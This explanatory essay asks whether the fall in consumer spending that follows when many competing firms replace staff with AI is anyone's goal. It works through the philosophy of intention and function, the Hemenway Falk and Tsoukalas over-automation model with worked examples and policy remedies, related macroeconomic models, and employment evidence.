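# Who intends the harm when many firms cut costs with AI?

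## What it means to say that an outcome reflects a goal

An aggregate outcome is a result that many separate decisions produce together but none produces alone. Traffic jams and bank runs are examples, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) at work may produce another. A firm that replaces staff with AI lowers its costs, but the people it lays off are also customers, and if enough firms do the same, all of them may end up selling less. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents an economic model in which competing firms automate more than is good even for their own owners. People often say that the companies want such results, or that the system is set up to produce them. Whether such claims are ever literally true, and of whom, depends on what it takes for an outcome to reflect a goal.

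Consider twenty competing firms whose customers are largely one another's employees. At each firm, a group of staff earns $20 million a year between them. An AI system can do their work for $10 million, so a firm that switches saves $10 million a year. The people it lays off find some other income, but they spend $14 million a year less on what the twenty firms sell. The firms go on producing as much as before, so prices fall, and since they share the market equally, each takes in $0.7 million less. (The figures are invented.)

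If all twenty firms switch, each saves $10 million a year but loses $14 million in revenue (twenty times $0.7 million). Each firm is then $4 million a year worse off than if none had switched, many people have lost their jobs, and total spending has fallen by $280 million. Was that fall in spending anyone's goal?

### Why every firm switches

Economists call an effect that a decision has on people who had no part in making it an externality. Here it is a demand externality, because one firm's layoffs reduce what workers can spend and so reduce other firms' sales. Of the $14 million that a single firm's layoffs take out of the market, the firm itself loses $0.7 million and its nineteen rivals lose $13.3 million. The best-known proof that competitive markets leave no gains unused assumes no such effects on third parties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) explains,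 so the proof does not apply here.

The table gives the change in one firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, compared with a world in which nobody switches.

| | The other 19 keep their staff | The other 19 switch to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its staff** | 0 | −13.3 |
| **This firm switches to AI** | +9.3 | −4.0 |

In either column, a firm is $9.3 million better off if it switches. Switching is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice for a player whatever the others do. When all twenty firms switch, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If one firm went back to its old staff, its payoff would drop from −$4 million to −$13.3 million. Yet every firm prefers the outcome where none switch (top left) to the one where all do (bottom right).

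A game with this pattern is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers two arrested robbers, held apart, a deal for confessing. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Knowing more does not prevent the outcome, since the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model can see exactly how layoffs affect spending and still over-automate. A promise of restraint would have to be binding, because a firm that expected the other nineteen to keep theirs would still gain $9.3 million by breaking its own.

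### Intending, foreseeing, causing, having a function

Asking whether a manager who approves the switch at one of these firms "meant" to shrink spending raises at least four questions, which have different answers.

To intend a result is to aim at it and adjust one's means to bring it about. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists marks of intention, including that agents track whether they are succeeding and that they need not intend every side effect they expect. The manager tracks her wage bill. If the AI system cost more than the supplier promised, she would renegotiate or look for another. She does not check that shoppers are spending less, and she would be relieved if they kept spending.

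*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect it. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. The same test can be applied to the manager. If she were guaranteed the $10 million saving with her staff in place, she would have no reason to switch. If spending were guaranteed to fall whether or not she switched, she would still switch, because the table gives her the same $9.3 million in both columns.

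The test gives a fairly clear answer even when the firm's saving and the workers' loss seem too closely linked to separate, since a wage the firm does not pay is a wage somebody does not receive. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness and have no agreed solution to it. In this case, however, the manager's plan would succeed just as well if the laid-off staff found equally good jobs the next day. She aims to stop paying them, and their being poorer does not help the plan work.

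A different manager could make the same decision with a different intention. Suppose the AI system costs exactly as much as the staff, and she switches because she has worked out that the layoffs will help push sales low enough to bankrupt her weaker rivals. She would not switch if sales were going to fall that far anyway. This manager does intend the fall in sales, or her part of it, but an outsider who saw only the layoffs could not distinguish her from the first manager.

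Foreseeing a harm means believing that it will happen, and the ordinary manager may well believe this. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A manager who believes him and remembers that employees are also customers has most of what she needs to foresee the harm. In the textbook contrast, a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's will intends their deaths, while one who hits a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die only foresees them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, calling a harm merely foreseen does not show that the agent bears no responsibility for it, or that causing it was permissible.

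Ordinary language and the law further blur the line between intended and foreseen harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He does not intend to harm the people inside, yet most of us would say that he poisons them intentionally. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes the legal term "oblique intent", which covers side effects so likely that the law treats them as intended. It is doubtful how far this applies to the manager, because her own $14 million is close to certain but the other $266 million depends on nineteen firms she does not run. Joshua Knobe's research also found that people are readier to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, so some of the confidence with which people say that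 firms "want" a slump may come from disapproval rather than observation.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) treats a cause as something that makes a difference, meaning that without it the effect would not have happened, and with it, in similar circumstances, the effect would happen again. List applies this test to mental states and the actions that follow from them, but it also works for actions and their results. By this test, the manager's decision caused $14 million of lost spending. The claim that she caused the whole fall in spending is mostly false, because spending would still have fallen by $266 million if she had kept her staff. The twenty decisions together did cause the whole fall.

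Function is the hardest of the four to keep apart from intention, because something can have a function without anybody having a goal. The heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a throbbing sound. According to *Function and Teleology*, pumping explains why the heart is there and the sound does not. On Larry Wright's influential 1973 analysis, which *Functional explanation* summarises, F is a thing's function when the thing is there because it does F, and F results from its being there. By this test, holding down costs is a function of the manager's post, since the firm created the post and keeps paying for it for that reason. Nobody created or keeps the post because it shrinks consumer spending, so that effect is a side effect, like the heart's sound.

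Wright's conditions have a known weakness, however, because a feedback loop can meet them without having a purpose. A pebble props up a rock in a stream, and the rock keeps the current from washing the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, so it meets both conditions, but propping up rocks is not what the pebble is for. The same problem could arise in markets. If falling sales drove firms into still deeper staff cuts, the cuts would persist partly because they shrink spending, and a hasty reading of Wright would treat the drop in spending as their purpose.

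### Where a goal might be found

So far we have examined only the manager. The AI system that took over the work might also have a goal, as might the firm or the market in which the twenty firms compete.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established way to reliably attribute goals to AI systems. They had a language model steer through small mazes towards a goal square, compared its moves with the best route, and tried to decode its map and plans from its internal activity. In mazes that contained a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Someone who watched only those runs might conclude that its goal was to collect keys. The twenty firms' AI systems may have the goal of settling insurance claims, for example, or no goal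 at all, and nothing in the case requires them to represent consumer spending.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a firm can have goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the dispute to Peter French and Manuel Velasquez. French held that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules combine the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation itself. Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, and that a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If French is right, a firm can intend to save $10 million, but showing that it also intends the slump would take a further argument.

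*Shared Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, though a film of the two scenes would look the same. In a market, twenty firms that each switch to save money resemble the people escaping the rain, while firms carrying out a secret agreement would resemble the dancers. Knowing the overall result does not make separate actions a joint one. Searle also imagines business-school graduates who have all learned that selfishness serves humanity, and who each pursue their own profit with that in mind. They still do not act together, and by the same reasoning, twenty managers who had all studied the payoff table would not either.

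Finding a goal at one level does not settle whether there is one at another. The United States once paid for physics research to win the space race, but a graduate student living on that money might have cared only about a career and a mortgage. List points out that an accurate description of a computer's circuits does not falsify a description of the software it runs. By the same reasoning, a complete record of what every manager wanted would not rule out a goal at the level of the firm, though it would not establish one either. To establish one, List asks whether treating something as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. Thermostats fail this test, but List thinks firms arguably pass it.

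### Four views, and what depends on them

People can agree on every figure in the case and still hold different views of it. There are four to consider:

- The shrinkage is nobody's goal, only the unplanned sum of decisions that each aimed at something else.
- Firms are agents in their own right, and they answer for harm that they foresee even if they do not aim at it.
- Competition has a purpose of its own, whatever the people and firms inside it happen to want.
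- Responsibility does not depend on intent, so the firms may owe something for the harm even if no one had it as a goal.

None of these requires a secret agreement. Whether there was one is a question of evidence, and a yes would change the case itself.

Whether anyone aimed at lower spending affects how one explains the layoffs and what one expects next. Someone with that aim would look for another way to achieve it if the authorities blocked this one. If nobody had that aim, the layoffs should stop once switching to AI is no longer profitable.

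It also affects blame. The loss is $280 million, and no manager made a difference of more than $14 million to it. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, calls this kind of shortfall a "responsibility gap" and argues that holding organised groups responsible in their own right can close some of these gaps. That might help inside each firm, where sometimes no single department is fully responsible. It helps less with the gap between the firms, because twenty rivals are not an organised group.

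Prosecution is the obvious remedy for a conspiracy, but if there is none, replacing the managers achieves nothing, since their successors would face the same payoffs. A tax of $13.3 million on each firm that switches, equal to the loss that firm causes its rivals, would turn the $9.3 million gain into a $4 million loss, so the manager would keep her staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies in their model and find that only a tax of this type, known as a Pigouvian tax, removes the excess completely. The tax would be less dependable against the manager who wanted her rivals bankrupt, since she might be willing to pay it.

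## A model in which every firm gains by automating and all can lose

The twenty firms in the example could either keep a whole group of staff or replace all of it. Most real firms can also give some tasks to AI and leave others to people, and the first tasks are usually easier to hand over than the last. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include this option in their model, so it can be used to calculate how much competing firms will automate, and how much automation would earn them the most if they decided together. The formulas for both amounts come from the paper's first version, from March 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have since softened some of its conclusions, most clearly in a revision of 20 November 2026.

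### How far each firm goes

Each of N firms has the same amount of work, divided into tasks. A person does a task for a wage w and an AI system does it for c, so every task that a firm automates saves it s = w − c. Automating the task also costs the market some sales. Workers spend a share λ (lambda) of their income on the firms' products, and those who lose work recover a share η (eta) of the lost wages from new jobs, benefits or other sources. One automated task therefore reduces the firms' combined sales by

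ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms share the market equally, so the firm that automates the task loses ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. The firm also has to integrate the AI system into its business, which gets harder as it runs out of easy tasks. Once it has automated a share α (alpha) of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα, where k measures how quickly the cost rises.

A firm gains from automating one more task as long as the saving exceeds its own lost sales plus the cost of integration. It stops where s = ℓ/N + kα, which gives

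α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

Someone who owned all the firms would count the whole of the lost sales and would stop sooner, at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

This lower level is the cooperative optimum, the level of automation that would maximise the firms' combined profit. (Where a formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, firms automate nothing or everything.)

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, k is 1, and there are twenty firms. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30 percent of lost wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the same values in one of their illustrations, but with seven firms. These values are not estimates of any real economy.

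The saving is then 0.7 per task, and the lost sales are 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. The firm bears a twentieth of that loss, or 0.0175. Each firm therefore automates 0.7 − 0.0175 = 0.6825 of its tasks, or 68 percent. The cooperative optimum is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, or 35 percent.

When all firms automate the same share α, each firm's profit changes by (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 per unit of labour it began with. This is a gain of 0.061 at the optimum and 0.006 at the 68 percent that competing firms automate, so they keep about a tenth of the gain they would have made at the optimum. Workers lose more, as their income per unit of labour, including what they recover, falls from 1 to 0.76 at the optimum and to 0.52 when firms compete.

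In this example the firms are still slightly better off than if AI did not exist, but worse off than they could have been. If workers recover a little less of their lost wages, 20 percent instead of 30, each firm ends up 0.027 worse off than with no AI, although restraint would have earned it 0.045.

The cooperative optimum is a lenient standard because it counts only profits. The March text also includes a planner who gives some weight to workers' income. With the original numbers, a planner who put one third of the weight on workers' income and two thirds on profits would allow no automation.

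### Why foresight does not help

The table gives the change in one firm's profit per unit of labour, compared with a world without automation.

| | The other 19 automate 35% | The other 19 automate 68% |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 35%** | +0.061 | −0.049 |
| **This firm automates 68%** | +0.117 | +0.006 |

The firm does better in the lower row whatever its rivals do. Their automation reduces its profit by an amount that doesn't depend on its own choice. The firm loses 0.116 in sales if they automate 35 percent of their tasks and 0.227 if they automate 68 percent. In both cases, automating one more of its own tasks still saves it 0.7, minus 0.0175 in lost sales and the cost of integration. Automating 68 percent is therefore a dominant strategy, and a manager who foresaw the slump perfectly would still choose it.

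Foresight would matter more in a bank run. Depositors who expect others to stay calm have no reason to withdraw their money, so a credible reassurance can end the panic. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas distinguish their case from such problems, in which people only need to agree on which of several stable outcomes to aim for. In their model the restrained outcome is not stable, because even a firm that fully trusted its rivals to hold back would move from 0.061 to 0.117 by automating further.

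### More competitors and better AI

A single firm with no rivals would bear the whole loss of sales, so it would automate 35 percent of its tasks, the same as the cooperative optimum. The share rises to 52.5 percent with two firms, 63 percent with five, 68 percent with twenty and nearly 70 percent with a hundred. Most of the excess automation appears with the first few competitors. Profits fall more gradually, from 0.046 per unit of labour with two firms to 0.022 with five and 0.001 with a hundred. The calculation leaves out the other harms a monopolist can do, so it does not show that monopoly would be better for the public.

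If the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to 0.1 per task, competing firms automate 88 percent of their tasks, but the share that would maximize their combined profit also rises, to 55 percent. The gap stays at 33 percentage points, and because the possible gain is now larger, the firms keep almost two thirds of it. Firms do worse when AI is only moderately cheaper than people. At a cost of 0.7, each automated task saves 0.3 but destroys 0.35 in sales, so the firms' combined profit would be highest with no automation. Each firm still automates 28 percent of its tasks, and all end up 0.054 worse off than without AI.

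According to the March abstract, "better" AI, meaning AI that produces more per task, makes the excess larger. A firm that uses such AI expects to take customers from its rivals. When all of them use it, nobody's market share changes, and they have spent money on integration for nothing. For example, if AI produces 10 percent more per task than a person does, and customers other than the firms' own workers spend 0.6 per unit of labour, firms automate about 76 percent of their tasks, while the optimum stays at 35 percent, and they finish 0.021 below where they started.

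This result concerns profits and money wages. More output for the same spending means lower prices, so the measure understates what consumers gain, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge. They do not claim that more productive AI makes society poorer overall.

### What an automation tax does that other remedies do not

The automation tax in the March text equals the loss that a firm causes its rivals with each task it automates, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the worked example it comes to 0.3325 per automated task, and the firm's calculation becomes 0.7 − 0.3325 − 0.0175 = 0.35, the cooperative optimum. (The $13.3 million tax on the twenty firms in the earlier example follows the same formula, since it is nineteen twentieths of $14 million.)

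The table applies the March formulas for several remedies to the same numbers.

| Remedy | Firms automate | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 35% |
| An equal basic income for everyone | 68% | 35% |
| A tax on profits | 68% | 35% |
| Workers receive all the profits | 67% | 35% |
| Ten of the twenty firms decide jointly | 52.5% (the ten), 68% (the rest) | 35% |
| Retraining doubles recovered wages to 60% | 69% | 50% |
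| A tax of 0.3325 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to spending however much a firm automates, so it raises sales without changing the most profitable level of automation. A tax on profits takes the same proportion at every level of automation, so it doesn't change the most profitable level either. Even giving workers all the profits hardly helps, because they spend only half of what they receive on the firms' products, and most of that goes to other firms. Retraining does narrow the gap, but it does so by raising the level of automation that is best for the group towards the level the firms already choose.

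Falling wages do not solve the problem either, although they make people cheaper relative to AI. If wages in the example fell to 0.8, the gap would shrink from 33 percentage points to 27, and the workers who kept their jobs would earn a fifth less.

The table does not include the tax payments. At the optimum, firms would pay a tax of 0.116 per unit of labour, more than the 0.061 they gain from automating, so they would be worse off than without the tax unless the government returned the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that an equal refund to every firm restores the full gain. They think it more natural to spend the revenue on the displaced workers, which would also raise the share of wages those workers recover and so reduce the tax needed later. To collect the tax, a government would have to measure how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad.

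In Forward Future's *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, a guest contributor who founded a basic-income charity calls the model's core idea "genuinely good" but argues that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are wrong about basic income. The two sides may be closer than the headline suggests. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a basic income would raise living standards, and they say their result does not cover every possible design. The result rules out basic income as a way to slow automation, but people seldom want one mainly for that reason.

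### From "only a tax" to "need not eliminate"

In the March abstract, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas list the remedies that fail and conclude that "only" an automation tax can work. By August they had dropped "only". The abstract quoted by Ganz (2026) in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* says that such a tax can work and describes the setting as "a transitioning economy". In the revision of 20 November, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that the other remedies "need not eliminate" the problem.

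The later wording, "need not", is weaker than "cannot" because it means only that success is not assured. It also fits the March formulas better, because they already contained exceptions. The gap closes completely if displaced workers recover all their lost income, or if all twenty firms can make a binding agreement. Full profit-sharing also closes it if workers spend everything they earn on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas thought these conditions unrealistic, and they may be right, but that judgement about the world can't be derived from the algebra.

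The November revision also makes the result for general equilibrium depend on adjustment frictions. In general equilibrium, all markets in an economy have adjusted to one another. Adjustment frictions are obstacles that slow or prevent this. The March model covers one sector and treats most of the rest of the economy as fixed. If the result for the whole economy requires frictions, the harm is most plausible while workers and money are still moving to new uses. It could still be serious, because people who lose their jobs in a transition can wait years for it to end.

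### Where the missing money goes

Critics have focused on what the model leaves out. *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand* points to the model's single closed sector, its identical firms and its assumption that owners spend none of their profits. The last of these looks the most damaging, because the money firms save on wages does not disappear.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas had anticipated the point about owners. The March text includes an extension in which owners spend part of their profits on the firms' products. If they spent half, firms in the worked example would still automate 67 percent of their tasks, while the optimum would remain 35 percent. But if AI cost nothing to integrate, the same spending would replace all the sales that automation destroys, because half of the 0.7 saved on each task equals the 0.35 lost. With integration costs, firms spend much of the saving on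 installing the AI systems, so less of it becomes profit.

But somebody receives that money, and somebody receives the 0.3 that a firm pays for each automated task. The staff and shareholders of AI suppliers and installers buy things too. The March demand equation has no term for their spending, so it probably overstates the loss for the economy as a whole, though not necessarily for firms whose products those people do not buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single sector makes their estimate too low, because layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. Both effects are real, and the model cannot show which is larger.

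Another objection is that automation can make a product so much cheaper that people buy far more of it, and making it then takes more workers than before, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*. The basic March model excludes this by assuming that each firm produces the same amount however much it automates. Where customers want much more of a product at a lower price, the model could be wrong even about whether automation adds or removes jobs.

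In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026), the economist Josh Hendrickson rejects the forecast of mass joblessness altogether. He imagines two growers. Betty can produce 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot she grows, while Adam gives up only a quarter, so they grow more in total if Betty leaves the carrots to Adam. By the same logic, people would still have work if AI were better at everything, as long as using AI for one task means giving up another. This is a good reason to expect that displaced workers will find new work, but it does not show that the new work will pay as well as the old. The automation model requires only that it pay less, so someone who finds a new job at 30 percent of the old wage still fits the worked example.

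The dispute therefore depends largely on η, the share of lost wages that comes back. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe how automation displaces workers from existing tasks, while new tasks in which people have the advantage bring workers back. In their analysis of American data, employment grew more slowly over the previous three decades partly because displacement had sped up and the creation of new tasks had weakened. New tasks can offset some displacement, but they are not guaranteed to keep pace with it.

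The investor David George is more confident. In an essay that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*, George accuses the pessimists of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. He points out that America lost about a million bookkeepers after the spreadsheet arrived and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Lichtenberg notes that George's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested billions in AI, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. The argument only partly succeeds against the layoff model, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not assume a fixed amount of work. Under their formula, firms would automate too little if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, but they doubt that this will happen quickly enough.

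As evidence, they cite 1993 research by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, who found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. This finding is less decisive than it looks, because total spending depends on what all workers earn. A bookkeeper may never recover her old salary while a newly hired analyst elsewhere earns more than the bookkeeper did. The bookkeeper would still be worse off, but other firms might not lose any customers.

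### When a central bank can turn the slump into a boom

Even if workers as a group earn less, a slump does not have to follow. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) starts from the same demand externality but adds a central bank, a government and investment. In that model, the same wave of automation can lead to a slump or a boom.

Fornaro and Wolf model an economy with workers, who spend all they earn, and owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. In a numerical example, AI raises capital's share of national income from 40 to 43 percent and the amount the economy could produce by 10 percent. They call these figures highly speculative.

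Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, unchanged. Workers spend all their income, so the economy is in balance only when the owners' income equals what they consume and invest. At a given interest rate, only one total income for the owners meets this condition, and automation does not change it. If that same total now makes up 43 percent of national income instead of 40, national income must have fallen to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7 percent, even though the economy could produce 10 percent more.

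Workers' income falls by about 12 percent because they get a smaller share of a smaller total income, while the owners' total income does not change. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, owners always earn less than they would have if firms had shown restraint. Both models predict too little spending, but only theirs gives owners a financial reason to want it stopped.

If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10 percent. Workers lose at first, but in the long run they end up about 4.5 percent better off than before AI, with a smaller share of a larger total. Investment drives the early boom, because firms need more equipment to make full use of the technology.

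Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to this outcome. Automation initially reduces the demand for labour, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank has to tolerate some inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which the bank cannot set. Output would then stay below what the economy could produce, even if the bank wanted to raise it.

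For such cases they propose that the government pay part of firms' wage bills with money from a tax on the owners of capital. The subsidy holds down prices by making workers cheaper to employ, and supports spending by raising their income. Fornaro and Wolf assume it is too small to affect which tasks firms automate, so unlike an automation tax, it doesn't reduce automation.

The difference comes mostly from what each model contains. In the basic March model, AI does a task more cheaply than a person but produces no more, and no interest rate exists to turn savings into investment. An automation tax is the best of the listed remedies in that setting, but the list doesn't include monetary policy. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a tax that held back automation would also reduce the extra output that automation brings. The tax might still make sense if interest rates had reached their floor and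 the government would not pay for subsidies. Fornaro and Wolf say that policy may decide whether a slump happens, but they do not say that one is likely.

The table of payoffs for the twenty firms therefore does not determine how much total spending falls. If the central bank could have prevented the fall by cutting interest rates and chose not to, its decision also affected the outcome, even though the bank replaced nobody with AI.

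### What the employment figures show so far

The clearest signs of an effect are among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In May, Lichtenberg cited an earlier Stanford figure of 16 percent. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total staff numbers.

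Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider weakness in the labour market.

Studies of the whole workforce mostly find little change. Lichtenberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, concluded in April 2026 that its data on AI and jobs showed stability. He also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper in which more than 90 percent of firms estimated that AI had had no effect on their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases.

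Workers give a similar account. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. A survey like this can miss the effect that the Stanford and French researchers found, because someone a firm never hired has no lost job to report.

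These figures show at most the first step of the harm in the model, and only for some young workers. In the next steps, workers as a group would earn less and then spend less, and firms other than the ones that automated would lose sales. None of the employment studies measures those steps. A graduate who cannot find a first job in software may take one in a shop, and the effect on total spending could be too small to detect. In March, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that they were identifying a weakness in the structure of the economy, and acknowledged that displacement was not yet large enough to have visible effects on profits.

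They suggest looking for falling profits at the same time as mass layoffs, since cheaper production would normally raise profits. The most promising places to look are industries with many competitors, such as customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at once. Finding this pattern would be strong evidence for the model, but not finding it would be weaker evidence against the model, because profits can rise even when the model holds. In the worked example with twenty firms, they rise by 0.006 per unit of labour. An observer would see slightly higher profits and many fewer jobs, and could discover the firms' loss only by calculating that restraint would have earned them ten times as much.

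## The view that the harm is nobody's goal

The firms in the layoff model want only to raise their own profits, but they end up losing sales, which none of them wanted. Philosophers and economists explained social outcomes this way long before AI. In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that people who invest at home because it feels safer than investing abroad also raise the nation's income, each led by an invisible hand to promote "an end which was no part of ...".

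An invisible-hand explanation shows how the separate actions of individuals produce an orderly social outcome without any joint design. The philosopher Robert Nozick named this type of explanation in 1974. Smith's examples turn out well for the public, but Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, points out that the term describes how a pattern arises, not whether it is desirable. An invisible-hand explanation can therefore account for a slump as well as prosperity.

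### The case against looking for a planner

Literature of Liberty's *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society* (1982) gives prices as an everyday example of an unintended result. Nobody buys bread in order to produce a price for it, but the purchases produce one. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that each member of an economy has only a fragment of the knowledge it depends on, so no one person could have planned the result. He also made the separate claim that unintended outcomes cannot be unjust. Each manager at the twenty firms knows her own wage bill and her AI supplier's prices, but none of them decided that total spending should fall by $280 million.

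In Karl Popper's example, someone selling a house in a small village hopes for a high price, but putting the house on the market pushes the price down. This case is closer to the layoffs, because the result is the opposite of what the person wants. Popper thought social science should mainly explain unintended results like this, including depressions. He contrasted this with the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who had an interest in it and planned it. He credited Marx with seeing that the capitalist is as unfree in the system as the worker.

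In the case of the twenty firms, it is hard to find anyone with an interest in the harm. Each firm loses $4 million a year, so if the managers could conspire effectively, they would profit by agreeing to keep their staff. The AI suppliers take in $200 million a year, so they have an interest in the layoffs. But they don't benefit from the fall in spending, because the firms pay for the AI however much the laid-off staff spend.

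The view that the harm is nobody's goal applies only to the fall in total spending, because managers plan each round of layoffs. The economist Dennis Robertson compared firms to lumps of butter in a pail of buttermilk, since each firm is deliberately planned within an economy that nobody plans as a whole.

In *Popper Revisited*, the philosopher Charles Pigden objects that Popper refuted a theory nobody holds. No sane person thinks that every social event results from a successful plot, and real plots are common. The reign of Elizabeth I included the Ridolfi, Throckmorton and Babington plots. Pigden is right that Popper's general argument cannot rule out a plot in a particular case. The payoffs of the twenty firms are a better argument against a plot, because every firm has a reason to switch without one and no firm has a reason to join a plot to shrink spending.

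### Schelling's street and the twenty firms

Nozick describes two mechanisms that can produce a pattern without a planner. In an equilibrium process, people adjust to their local conditions, which changes conditions for others nearby, until the adjustments add up to a pattern. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever does not fit the pattern.

The economist Thomas Schelling's famous 1969 model of housing segregation shows an equilibrium process. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren 1987) describes a version in which 35 black and 35 white people live in a single row of houses. Each person's neighbourhood is their own house and the four nearest on each side. People are happy in a mixed neighbourhood as long as their own group is not a minority there. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition.

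These wishes could all be met on a fully mixed street. If black and white residents alternated, a person in the middle of the street would be in a group of five among the nine people in their neighbourhood. Even at the ends nobody would be in a minority, so nobody would move. In a random arrangement, however, some stretches happen to have more of one group. People in the minority there move away, and each move changes the mix in both the place they leave and the place they join, which can make others dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the street has split into six segregated clusters. None of the residents wanted segregation, though a visitor might conclude that they did.

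The same visitor could make the same mistake about twenty firms that all cut staff in one year. Both cases fit the aggregate type of invisible-hand explanation, which the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described in a 1978 article. In this type, a mechanism combines many people's separate actions into an overall pattern.

The layoffs are a simpler case than Schelling's street. His residents often move because others have moved, but each firm gains $9.3 million by switching to AI whatever the others do, so the result does not depend on a chain reaction. An alternating street would stay mixed unless people moved for some other reason, whereas twenty firms that had all kept their staff would each have a reason to switch. The outcome is also worse for the participants, because the firms end up poorer while the residents end up satisfied.

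Filtering could strengthen the effect. Suppose that any firm losing more than $10 million a year goes bankrupt, and that managers decide about AI by temperament rather than calculation. Once fifteen firms have switched, each of the other five loses $10.5 million and fails, while each of the fifteen loses $0.5 million and survives. Every remaining firm has then automated, even if no manager compared the figures. Nozick notes that the adjustments of some participants can create the filter that others face, as happens here when the layoffs at fifteen firms bankrupt the other five.

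Ullmann-Margalit's second type, the functional-evolutionary explanation, requires more than such a filter. It explains why a practice lasts by what the practice does for its society. Curren's example, taken from the sociologist Robert Merton, is that the rain ceremonies of the Hopi may last because they regularly bring a scattered people together. Lower consumer spending does nothing comparable for an economy, so AI cost-cutting fits the aggregate type. Curren doubts that the functional-evolutionary type is separate, and argues that any genuine examples would be a special class of aggregate explanation.

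The distinction has political consequences. In *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) attributes the conservative use of the invisible hand against social planners to a failure to distinguish the two types. A practice that has outlasted its competitors may have merits that reformers overlook, but a pattern that is only the sum of separate choices has not been tested against alternatives in this way. That nobody designed the fall in spending is therefore no reason to leave it alone.

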